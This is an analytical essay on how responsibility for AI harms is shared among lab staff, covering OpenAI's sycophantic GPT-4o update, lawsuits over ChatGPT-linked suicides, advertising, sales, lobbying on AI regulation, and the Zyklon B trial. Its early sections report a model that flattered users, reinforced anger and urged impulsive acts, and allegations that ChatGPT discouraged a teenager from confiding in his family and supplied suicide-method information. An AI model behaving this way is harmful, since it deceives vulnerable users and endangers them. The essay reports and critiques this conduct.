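On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

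The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards a model's answers according to several signals, such as whether they are correct or safe. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

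The finished update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred the update's answers and were more likely to come back daily. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

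Experienced staff also talked to the model before launch, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. A manager who hears only that the tone seems odd has a better excuse for approving the launch than one who hears that the model flatters people, which OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged.

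It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI writes only that "we decided to launch". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. That makes him partly responsible for how the company weighed the evidence, but it doesn't show that he personally overruled the testers.

OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call". It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours. Few harmful releases are so easy to withdraw, but OpenAI couldn't undo anything that users had done on the model's advice in the meantime. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

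OpenAI's choice of which version to restore may deserve more criticism than the launch of the April update. The company went back to its late-March update, although Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, including that one, had been too sycophantic. It didn't want to lose the March version's improvements in maths, science and coding. That version remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Anyone who argued for restoring it knew about the problem by then, so they had less excuse than the people who approved the April update. But they also had a better reason, since going back further would have taken useful abilities away from many people.

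### Growth targets and vulnerable users

Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product. By April 2025, the proportion of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of the company's success.

OpenAI says it watches this figure because people return to a product they find useful. That is often true, but people also return to a chatbot they have come to depend on, and the figure includes both. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or unwell people may use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it did give growth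 staff a reason to worry about their heaviest users.

Some staff had worried much earlier. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and customers were becoming attached to its chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She says some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI later hired thousands of people, and a product manager who arrived in 2024 might never have heard of her tests. Before trying to get users to come back more often, he should still have asked whether anyone had studied the effect on vulnerable users.

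By October 2025 OpenAI's leaders knew about the danger. The company had estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, told staff that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

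If weekly users also grew by 5%, from 800 million to 840 million, and the new users were like the existing ones, about 28,000 of the new users would show such signs. A target that sounds modest could therefore bring in many vulnerable people, and whoever sets it can calculate roughly how many in advance. This figure isn't an estimate of how many people the target would harm, because many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT and the better safeguards might help some of them.

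### Whom the lawsuits blame

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. The original complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods.

He died two weeks before the April update, so the people who approved it did not contribute to his death. The complaint focuses on the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. It claims that OpenAI shortened its safety tests to release the model early and gave it features that encourage emotional dependence.

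Altman is the only person at OpenAI whom the complaint names. The other individual defendants are "John Doe Employees 1-10", placeholders for people whose names the family didn't know. The complaint describes them as executives, officers, managers and engineers who took part in, directed or authorised the decision to bypass safety tests, overrode advice to delay, or prioritised engagement over suicide prevention. Inclusion therefore depends on what people did about a particular decision rather than on their job title, which excludes someone who only sold subscriptions.

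The complaint treats investors similarly. It alleges that some of them pressed OpenAI to launch early, knowing this would cut the tests short, and doesn't sue them just for supplying money. If the Raines' lawyers are right to draw the line there, paying for a company's work makes someone much less complicit than using the payment to influence a decision.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argues ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product.

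His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to how much difference ChatGPT made, but they don't show that it made none, because a person already at risk can be pushed further. The argument from misuse seems weaker, morally if not legally. Gardner holds that only an abnormal intervention breaks a causal chain. It isn't abnormal for an unhappy teenager to confide in a chatbot that answers like a friend.

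Many other suits have followed. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) cites a count by NPR of more than 30 against AI companies before September 2026, most of them involving ChatGPT. Their lists of defendants are much alike:

- Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026) names Altman and adds ten unidentified employees.
- The estate in a Connecticut murder-suicide case sued unnamed employees and investors, according to Fortune (2025).
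- The parents of a student who died of an overdose named Altman and no other individual, PPC Land (2026) reports.
- Florida sued Altman as well as the company, and the Florida Attorney General alleges that he personally directed ChatGPT's design and deployment.

None of this shows that junior staff are blameless. Lawyers have practical reasons to pursue a company and its famous chief executive instead. Both can pay damages, and lawyers often can't know who did what until the company hands over its records.

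The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure. A San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases to be coordinated in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and in August another judge approved the lawyers who will lead them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge allowed a suit against OpenAI, Altman, "certain employees" and investors to continue alongside a similar state case. That ruling didn't decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

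Lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, suggest how courts could use company records to divide the blame among staff. One complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the future attacker's account in June 2025, that a safety team reviewed it and urged managers to tell the authorities, and that the company's leaders chose only to deactivate the account (Michigan Public, 2026). If this is true, the reviewers tried to prevent the harm, and their written advice is evidence in their favour and against the leaders.

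Marketing staff have more to fear from claims of deception than from claims of dangerous design. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, chiefly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. A marketer who wrote a reassuring advertisement for a dangerously designed product only helped it reach more people, but if she knew the safety claim was false, she also deceived parents herself.

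### Zoë Hitzig and advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 because the company had begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she had spent two years there as a researcher, guiding safety policies and helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She therefore had some part in planning the product.

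Hitzig objected to ads in ChatGPT because people had told it about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and advertisers could use this knowledge to manipulate them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that she also doubted the company would keep its promises. She doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself, and she accepts that models are expensive to run.

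Her objection applies much more strongly to some jobs than to others. An engineer who used someone's account of a failing marriage to choose which advertisements to show them would be doing what she feared, while a salesperson who places a clearly labelled advertisement for saucepans beside a recipe does nothing she condemned.

She also left early, when advertising in ChatGPT was new and easier to cancel. People who build the advertising business in its first year may do more to make it permanent than those who join later and sell more ads.

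Advertising also connects the two wrongs that product staff might contribute to. Users who see advertisements might bring in more money the longer they talk to ChatGPT, unlike subscribers on a fixed monthly fee. The growth team then has a financial reason to encourage the heavy use associated with the worst outcomes in the 2024 study, and the income can help pay for the next model.

### Tracing $10 million of sales

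AI companies need sales for revenue and as evidence to investors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the pressure on OpenAI to justify its valuation, then $500 billion, and its need for billions from investors to pay for staff, chips and data centres. The Decoder concludes that the company needs extraordinary revenue growth to support such a valuation.

Suppose a salesperson brings in $10 million of new sales a year. The figures in this example are invented to show the method, and they do not come from any lab's accounts. Computing power to serve the new customers costs $4 million. The lab spends half of the remaining $6 million on computing for research and training, and a third of that goes to the next large model:

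money for the next model = sales × share left after serving customers × share spent on research and training × share for that model

= $10 million × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/3 = $1 million

If revenue limits the lab's training because nobody will lend or invest more, the model's budget rises by $1 million. That is 0.1% of a $1 billion annual budget, or about nine hours' spending. It would hardly ever determine whether the lab trains the model. At most, the lab would make the model slightly larger or finish it slightly sooner.

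Now suppose investors would have paid for the whole budget anyway. The lab takes $6 million less from them, and its training plans don't change, so the sale adds nothing to the model.

The NESS test gives a different answer in this second case. Suppose the lab has $1.2 billion available for a model that costs $1 billion. The salesperson's $1 million and $999 million of the lab's other funds add up to exactly the amount needed. Without her $1 million, that set of funds would fall short, so her sale counts as a cause. The same is true of every other source of the lab's money.

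A salesperson usually can't know which of these situations her company is in. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that revenue limits training, she can expect to add $100,000 to spending on the model, or 1% of the original sale. If another salesperson would have won 80% of the same business, she adds only $20,000 by taking the job. As with a replaceable engineer, the $20,000 figure is relevant to whether she should accept the job, but not to how much blame she bears afterwards.

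Sales can also have a larger effect than the money they bring in, because they attract investment. Suppose investors value the lab at 20 times its yearly sales. An extra $10 million in yearly sales then raises its value by $200 million, and if the lab sells new shares equal to 5% of the company, it receives an extra $10 million from them. Customers' computing costs don't reduce this money, so with the same fractions going to research and to the next model, about $1.7 million of it reaches the model. With the $1 million from the sale itself, the total is about $2.7 million. But if the lab has already decided how much to raise, it will sell slightly fewer shares, and its existing owners will keep the gain.

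Investors' funding probably depends on sales, at least on total sales. No investor would notice one missing contract, but few would keep funding larger and larger models if all the contracts disappeared. If a thousand contracts of $10 million each persuade investors to fund a reckless training run, each salesperson is responsible for a small part of it, like each of Glover's bandits.

All these results depend on what limits the lab's training. If the lab has plenty of money but can't get enough chips or electricity, another sale won't speed up training until the supply improves. Serving the new customers might even take chips away from research and slow the next model down.

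### Growth leads and account staff

Most sales staff are also a long way from anything a future model does. Executives have to allocate the revenue from sales, researchers design and train the model, and the company decide to release it. A salesperson may have no idea, when signing a contract, what the next model will be able to do. Product staff are much closer to user harm, since a harmful feature can reach the public within days of their approving it.

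A growth lead and an account manager may both work on the commercial side, but their contributions are very different. The growth lead sets targets that affect what other people build. Suppose her target for daily use raises the chance that the company approves an over-flattering update from 50% to 60%. Her centrality to any such update that goes out is only 10 ÷ 60, or about 0.17. But GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year. If each had presented the same choice, her target would have led to an average of 0.5 extra harmful releases (5 × 0.1), even if she had attended no launch meetings.

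An account manager who sells ChatGPT to a bank for summarising documents has almost no part in harming teenagers. He didn't choose how the model talks to them, and the bank's employees use it for something else. He is more complicit if his client resembles Replika and its customers turn to chatbots when they are distressed. Somebody at OpenAI has to decide whether to supply such a company, and an account manager who knew of Krueger's results and pushed for the contract anyway would be close to the harm. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, so refusing a customer is a real option.

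Commercial staff lower down can also be plan-takers in the full sense. A data analyst who reports that users return more often to one version of a product than another has supplied a true, useful fact. She contributes more to any harm if she recommends that version and leaves out testers' complaints about it. Her manager is even more to blame if he bases her bonus only on the return rate, because that gives her a reason to omit the complaints.

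### The defence that users benefit

Product staff can reply that ChatGPT helps far more people than it harms. Hundreds of millions of people use it, mostly by choice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with it, including three deaths. They must have missed some cases, and OpenAI's estimates of users in distress are far higher. Even so, a product with this many users could do a great deal of good while contributing to some terrible outcomes.

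This is a strong argument against withdrawing ChatGPT but a much weaker defence of the features that did the harm, because users could have had the benefits without them. A model can correct people's code without flattering them, for example. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. The people who benefit are also mostly not the people who are harmed, so a student's better marks don't compensate a family whose child has died.

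Some users would answer that the flattery and warmth were the benefit. After GPT-5's release, people complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. During the argument over Replika, some OpenAI staff had said that adults should be free to do what they wanted, and OpenAI later let users choose a friendlier personality. Offering that choice is fairer than what OpenAI did in April 2025, when it changed the default without explanation. But respect for people's choices justifies much less when the user is a child, or is losing touch with reality and picks the version that agrees with him.

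Account staff can use the same defence with more success, because their part in any harm is usually small. If a hospital gets good software and the sale funds a few more hours of a training run, the benefit could easily outweigh the pro tanto blame. That benefit would not excuse a salesperson who won the contract by concealing a fault she knew could hurt patients.

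## Policy and lobbying staff: responsibility for weaker regulation

A lobbyist who hides a product's fault from legislators may do wider harm than a salesperson who hides it from one customer, because a whole population may go without a law that would have protected them. If the wrong lies in defeating such a law, policy staff are more directly involved than almost anyone else at a lab. Their letters often become public, so outsiders can compare what a company asked for with what it got.

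### What policy staff do and who pays them

Policy staff meet officials, draft amendments, write the company's public positions and commission research. Much of this is ordinary technical help. In 2024, for example, Anthropic's staff noticed that one clause of a California bill could be read as forbidding outside tests of a model until someone had tested it.

In-house staff know their company's products and often help decide its position. An outside lobbyist usually has several clients and is hired for their knowledge of a legislature, so they tend to argue for a position the client has already chosen. Political committees raise money to influence elections, and their donors may be a lab's executives rather than the lab itself. An OpenAI lobbyist who isn't involved with such a committee doesn't contribute to its campaigns just because the company's president funds them.

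### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high risk" systems. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials that they worried about general-purpose models falling into this category. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper, which Perrigo obtained through freedom of information requests (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023).

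OpenAI wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a model high-risk if its text or images could pass for a human's work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 left out the amendment and contained an exemption close to the one OpenAI had requested. Companies that make powerful general-purpose models would have a shorter list of duties instead, such as assessing risks and preventing illegal content.

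"They got what they asked for," an adviser at a digital rights group told Perrigo, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI's lobbying caused the outcome. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the heaviest duties on companies that apply AI to risky uses, rather than on those that build general models. Lawmakers might have written much the same text without OpenAI's white paper. That wouldn't excuse the staff who wrote the paper, just as an engineer isn't excused because other applicants would have taken the job.

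### The letters on California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to submit safety plans to California's attorney general and to be able to shut their models down. The state could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes it listed. It wanted them to drop a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to let the state act before harm occurred only in a few cases, such as when a company lied about its safety plan or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. In exchange, a developer whose poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it, even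 if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents, and for narrower whistleblower protections.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that his amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Legislators removed the proposed regulator from the bill and narrowed the state's powers to act early, but didn't resolve Anthropic's objections about incident reports and whistleblowers. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain.

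Whether Anthropic's staff helped or harmed the public depends on how much protection they gave up and how much that raised the bill's chance of becoming law. Suppose the original bill would have given one unit of protection and had a 30% chance of becoming law. If the amended bill would have given 0.7 units and had a 50% chance, the amendments raised expected protection from 0.3 to 0.35 units. If its chance was only 40%, they lowered expected protection to 0.28.

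OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter dated the same day as Anthropic's second. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models for national security reasons, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. He listed federal bills that OpenAI supported, including one to give the US AI Safety Institute congressional backing. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to state agencies overseeing the risk of biological and nuclear weapons. But he suggested no wording that would have won OpenAI's support, and Anthropic had told Newsom it feared Congress would not act in time.

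Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The main reasons in Kwon's letter were different. Newsom may not have listed everything that influenced him, but the difference is some evidence that OpenAI's letter did not decide the matter.

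### Overriding state law from Washington

Kwon's complaint about a patchwork is also the main argument for federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. The industry has pushed for this since at least 2025, mostly without success. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans revived the idea in November. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

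Congress then considered narrower versions. A bipartisan draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have limited the override to three years. In July 2026 its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on the largest developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force. She may proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

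The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has consistently argued for one national AI standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the group's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. In May 2026, the group also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

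The case for a single standard has some merit. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. But a company can object to conflicting rules without asking Congress to remove protections and put nothing comparable in their place.

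### Election money for and against regulation

Leading the Future, the largest network of political committees opposed to strict AI rules, began in August 2025 and says it raised $125 million by the end of that year. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. One affiliate backs Democrats, another backs Republicans, and a non-profit arm can run advertisements without naming its donors.

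Its main opponent, Public First, wants stricter regulation. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, are among its funders. Public First apparently spent more on the 2026 elections than Leading the Future did. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending at more than $63 million and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more.

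Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, which regulates AI developers. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept, gives a lower total of $21.3 million for both sides. Bores lost with more money behind him than against him, so the totals don't show that Leading the Future's spending beat him.

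His defeat left the RAISE Act in place, but it could discourage other legislators from writing similar laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog, accused Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" them. If she is right, the people who chose him as a target are principals in the wrong of frightening lawmakers away from AI regulation.

The campaign may also have backfired. Bores said the spending drew attention to AI. That November, voters elected Wiener and the lawmaker who wrote Colorado's AI law to Congress. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that AI committees changed tactics in response to opposition from both parties. In September, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

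David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear to obtain rules that suit it. The charge fits SB 1047 poorly, because the bill's duties would have fallen on Anthropic and other large developers while mostly sparing small ones. But even well-meaning staff who exaggerate a danger to pass a bill mislead legislators as much as staff who hide one.

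### Tom Cunningham and OpenAI's economic research

A company can also mislead lawmakers by choosing which research they see. Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to WIRED's sources, cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Other people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses.

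Kwon, who had signed the letter against SB 1047, responded in an internal message. He wrote that the company should discuss hard subjects, but that it was also "an actor in the world" and people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded the team's work.

Other evidence is mixed. Miles Brundage, who had left the year before, gave wanting more freedom to publish as one of his reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. But in April 2026, OpenAI released a study of the jobs most exposed to automation. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reports that the study's researchers thought workers in these jobs would not necessarily be the first to lose them. The study shows that OpenAI is willing to discuss the subject, but not that it would publish a gloomier result.

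If managers held back bad findings to weaken the case for regulation, they deceived the public. An economist who wrote only accurate reports would still have contributed to the deception if she knew that managers were releasing only the favorable ones, because her reputation made the selected reports more believable. If she didn't know, she is much less responsible. Cunningham can no longer lend his reputation to OpenAI's research, as he now studies AI capabilities at METR, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

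### The lobbyist's plan and the legislator's choice

A policy director who decides that the company will oppose a bill, and on what grounds, is a plan-maker. A junior analyst who checks the references in the company's letter opposing the bill is a plan-taker, and an outside lobbyist who delivers the company's message usually is too.

Lobbyists also tend to share the company's purpose more than engineers do. An engineer can keep a cluster running without caring what the model is for, but a lobbyist can hardly campaign against a bill without trying to stop it. Trying to stop a bill is wrongful only in some cases, such as when the lobbyist thinks the bill would protect people.

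Suppose two fully responsible members of a policy team each contribute 0.1 to defeating a protective law, a wrong with a badness of 0.8. One shares the wrongful purpose to a degree of 0.6, so her blame on Lepora and Goodin's formula is 0.08 + 0.6, or 0.68. The other supplied figures but privately hoped the bill would pass, so his blame is 0.08. This gap is probably too wide, since he acted against his own judgement.

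Both can say that legislators made the final choice. The Senate's vote on the moratorium and Connecticut's new law show that officials often refuse what the industry wants. But their independence reduces a lobbyist's responsibility only to the extent that they have other ways to learn the facts. A legislator who hears from several experts can correct for one misleading briefing, but his vote does little to excuse the lobbyist if he relies on the lab to explain what its models can do.

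### One member's share of five percentage points

Suppose a team of ten campaigns against a protective bill and lowers its chance of passing from 45% to 40%. Of every 100 such bills, 60 fail, and five of those would have passed without the campaign. The campaign's centrality to a defeat is therefore 5 ÷ 60, or about 0.08. If the ten members contribute equally and independently, each lowers the bill's chance of passing by half a percentage point and has a centrality of about 0.008.

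Equal shares are unlikely in practice. One member may have the committee chair's trust and account for three of the five points, leaving about 0.2 for each of the other nine. Or the campaign might collapse if any one of the ten left, so all five points would depend on each of them. Their shares would then add up to 50 points, ten times the campaign's effect, for the same reason that two engineers can both claim the days they saved.

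How much half a percentage point matters depends on the law. If the law would have saved 200 lives over ten years, the campaign loses 200 × 0.05 = 10 of them on average, and each equal member's share is one life. By the same calculation, a lobbyist who helps to stop a law that would have caused deaths gets credit for a share of the lives saved.

The loss is also smaller if legislators later pass an equivalent law. Suppose they do so after two years. If the law would have saved 20 lives each year, 40 lives are lost to the delay, so the campaign's expected loss falls to two lives and each member's share to 0.2. If 150 of the 200 lives depended on those first two years, the expected loss is 7.5 lives and each share is 0.75. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, made this point when he said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" in arguing against the proposed three-year override of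 state laws.

Victories for regulation aren't permanent either. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC thought the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

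### Opposing a bad bill, honest advocacy and deception

Some people oppose safety bills because they think the bills are bad. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 relied on tests and guidance that didn't exist yet and neglected present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. House Science Committee Democrats published her letter. A lobbyist who reaches the same conclusion after examining the bill may be mistaken, but she isn't trying to defeat protection for the public.

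A lobbyist can honestly present the strongest case for her employer and leave her opponents to present theirs, as long as she doesn't say or imply anything she knows to be false. CCIA's $600 billion estimate is legitimate evidence if she explains that it rests on the trade group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. She would deceive a senator if she told him that independent economists produced it.

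The campaign against SB 1047 included a claim that was at least misleading. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, organised a letter warning that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Brookings explains that the fear came from the bill's references to perjury, which in California requires knowingly stating something false. A developer who failed to foresee a misuse, and said so honestly, would not have committed perjury.

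A founder who signed after a quick look at the bill may have believed the claim. Wiener publicly called it "categorically false", and anyone who read his explanation and kept repeating it had much less excuse. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made the claim in their letters.

Predictions are harder to judge. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his bill would hinder investment and weaken America's technological lead. Nobody could check this prediction in advance, so it was deceptive only if the firm didn't believe it.

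Hiding who pays for a message can also mislead people, even if the message is true. Bot Mutiny reports The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If it did, staff who designed the arrangement are much more responsible than those who wrote the advertisements without knowing about it.

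### The right to petition

Lobbyists can defend their work as a normal part of democracy. The First Amendment to the US constitution protects the right to petition the government. Officials also need to hear from the companies that build a new technology in order to write good laws about it, and listening only to their favourites would be less fair. OpenAI says it sent its comments on the AI Act because European policymakers asked for them.

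This defence succeeds against the view that lobbying for a lab is wrong in itself. It does little to excuse someone who misleads officials, because the reason to hear from companies is that they know things officials don't. People can also deserve blame for saying something they have a right to say, as a newspaper may when it prints a cruel story.

Critics also accuse labs of warning the public about AI while privately lobbying against regulation. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems, and a month later Perrigo revealed OpenAI's lobbying in Europe. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summarised OpenAI's white paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

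The contradiction is only partial, because OpenAI wrote the paper in 2022, mostly about GPT-3 and an image generator. It is consistent to think that GPT-3 needed few rules and that much stronger models need a licence. But the company had also objected to treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, a rule that would also have covered GPT-3's successors. By 2023 its policy staff had good reason to tell European officials that those successors should be treated differently.

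The charge would be much stronger if a company told the public that its next model might be catastrophic but told lawmakers that the danger was imaginary, because it would be misleading at least one of them. Its lobbyist could hardly claim ignorance, since she would have read the company's warnings before contradicting them. Tobacco and oil companies have faced similar accusations of telling lawmakers something different from what they knew.

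## Arms and chemical suppliers: how courts separated owners, managers and technicians

Criminal courts have also had to decide who at a company knew and controlled enough to be held responsible for what customers did with its product. Some of the clearest cases involve businessmen who sold poison gas, or the chemicals for making it, to governments that killed people with it. The comparison with AI labs is about how judges separated owners, managers and technicians, not how grave the acts were.

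### The Zyklon B trial

Zyklon B was a pesticide made almost entirely of prussic acid. It was normally used to kill lice and other vermin, but the SS also used it to murder people in concentration camps. A Hamburg firm, Tesch & Stabenow, was the exclusive agent for the gas east of the River Elbe, an area that included Auschwitz. In supplying the gas, the firm only took the orders, and the manufacturer shipped directly to customers. Tesch & Stabenow also hired out technicians to fumigate buildings and taught the army and the SS how to use the gas.

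In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, who owned a chemical supply firm, his deputy Karl Weinbacher, and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. Prosecutors charged all three with supplying gas for the extermination of Allied nationals, "well knowing" its purpose. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the judge advocate, a lawyer who advised the officers hearing the case, told them they had to be sure that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused had known what it was for.

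The evidence against Tesch came mostly from his own office. A former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that in 1942 he had found a travel report by Tesch in the firm's files. Tesch had written that army leaders told him at a meeting of a plan to kill Jews with prussic acid, and that he offered to train SS men to do it. A stenographer said Tesch had told her that people were being gassed and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it. His lawyer argued that selling a product with legitimate uses could not be a war crime, but the court convicted Tesch.

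The evidence against Weinbacher was much weaker. The judge advocate told the court that no conversation or document showed directly that he knew how Auschwitz was using the gas. The prosecution relied on his position. Tesch travelled up to 200 days a year, and while he was away Weinbacher had Tesch's full authority to act for the firm. Prosecutors said he must have read the travel reports and seen how much gas Auschwitz was receiving, nearly two tons a month by early 1944. Weinbacher replied that he had read only some of the reports. The court convicted him too, and both men were hanged.

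Drosihn was a zoologist on a fairly low salary who spent about half the year travelling on business. He had checked delousing chambers at two concentration camps and visited a third. He said he had once reported to Tesch that he had seen things in the camps contrary to human dignity. The judge advocate asked whether any evidence showed that Drosihn could influence or prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, nothing he knew about its use could make him guilty.

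The court acquitted him. The official report gives no reasons for the verdict, so the officers may have thought that he had no power over the supply, that he didn't know about the killings, or both. But the judge advocate advised that an employee who knows of a crime and keeps working for the supplier isn't guilty of the supply if he has no influence over it.

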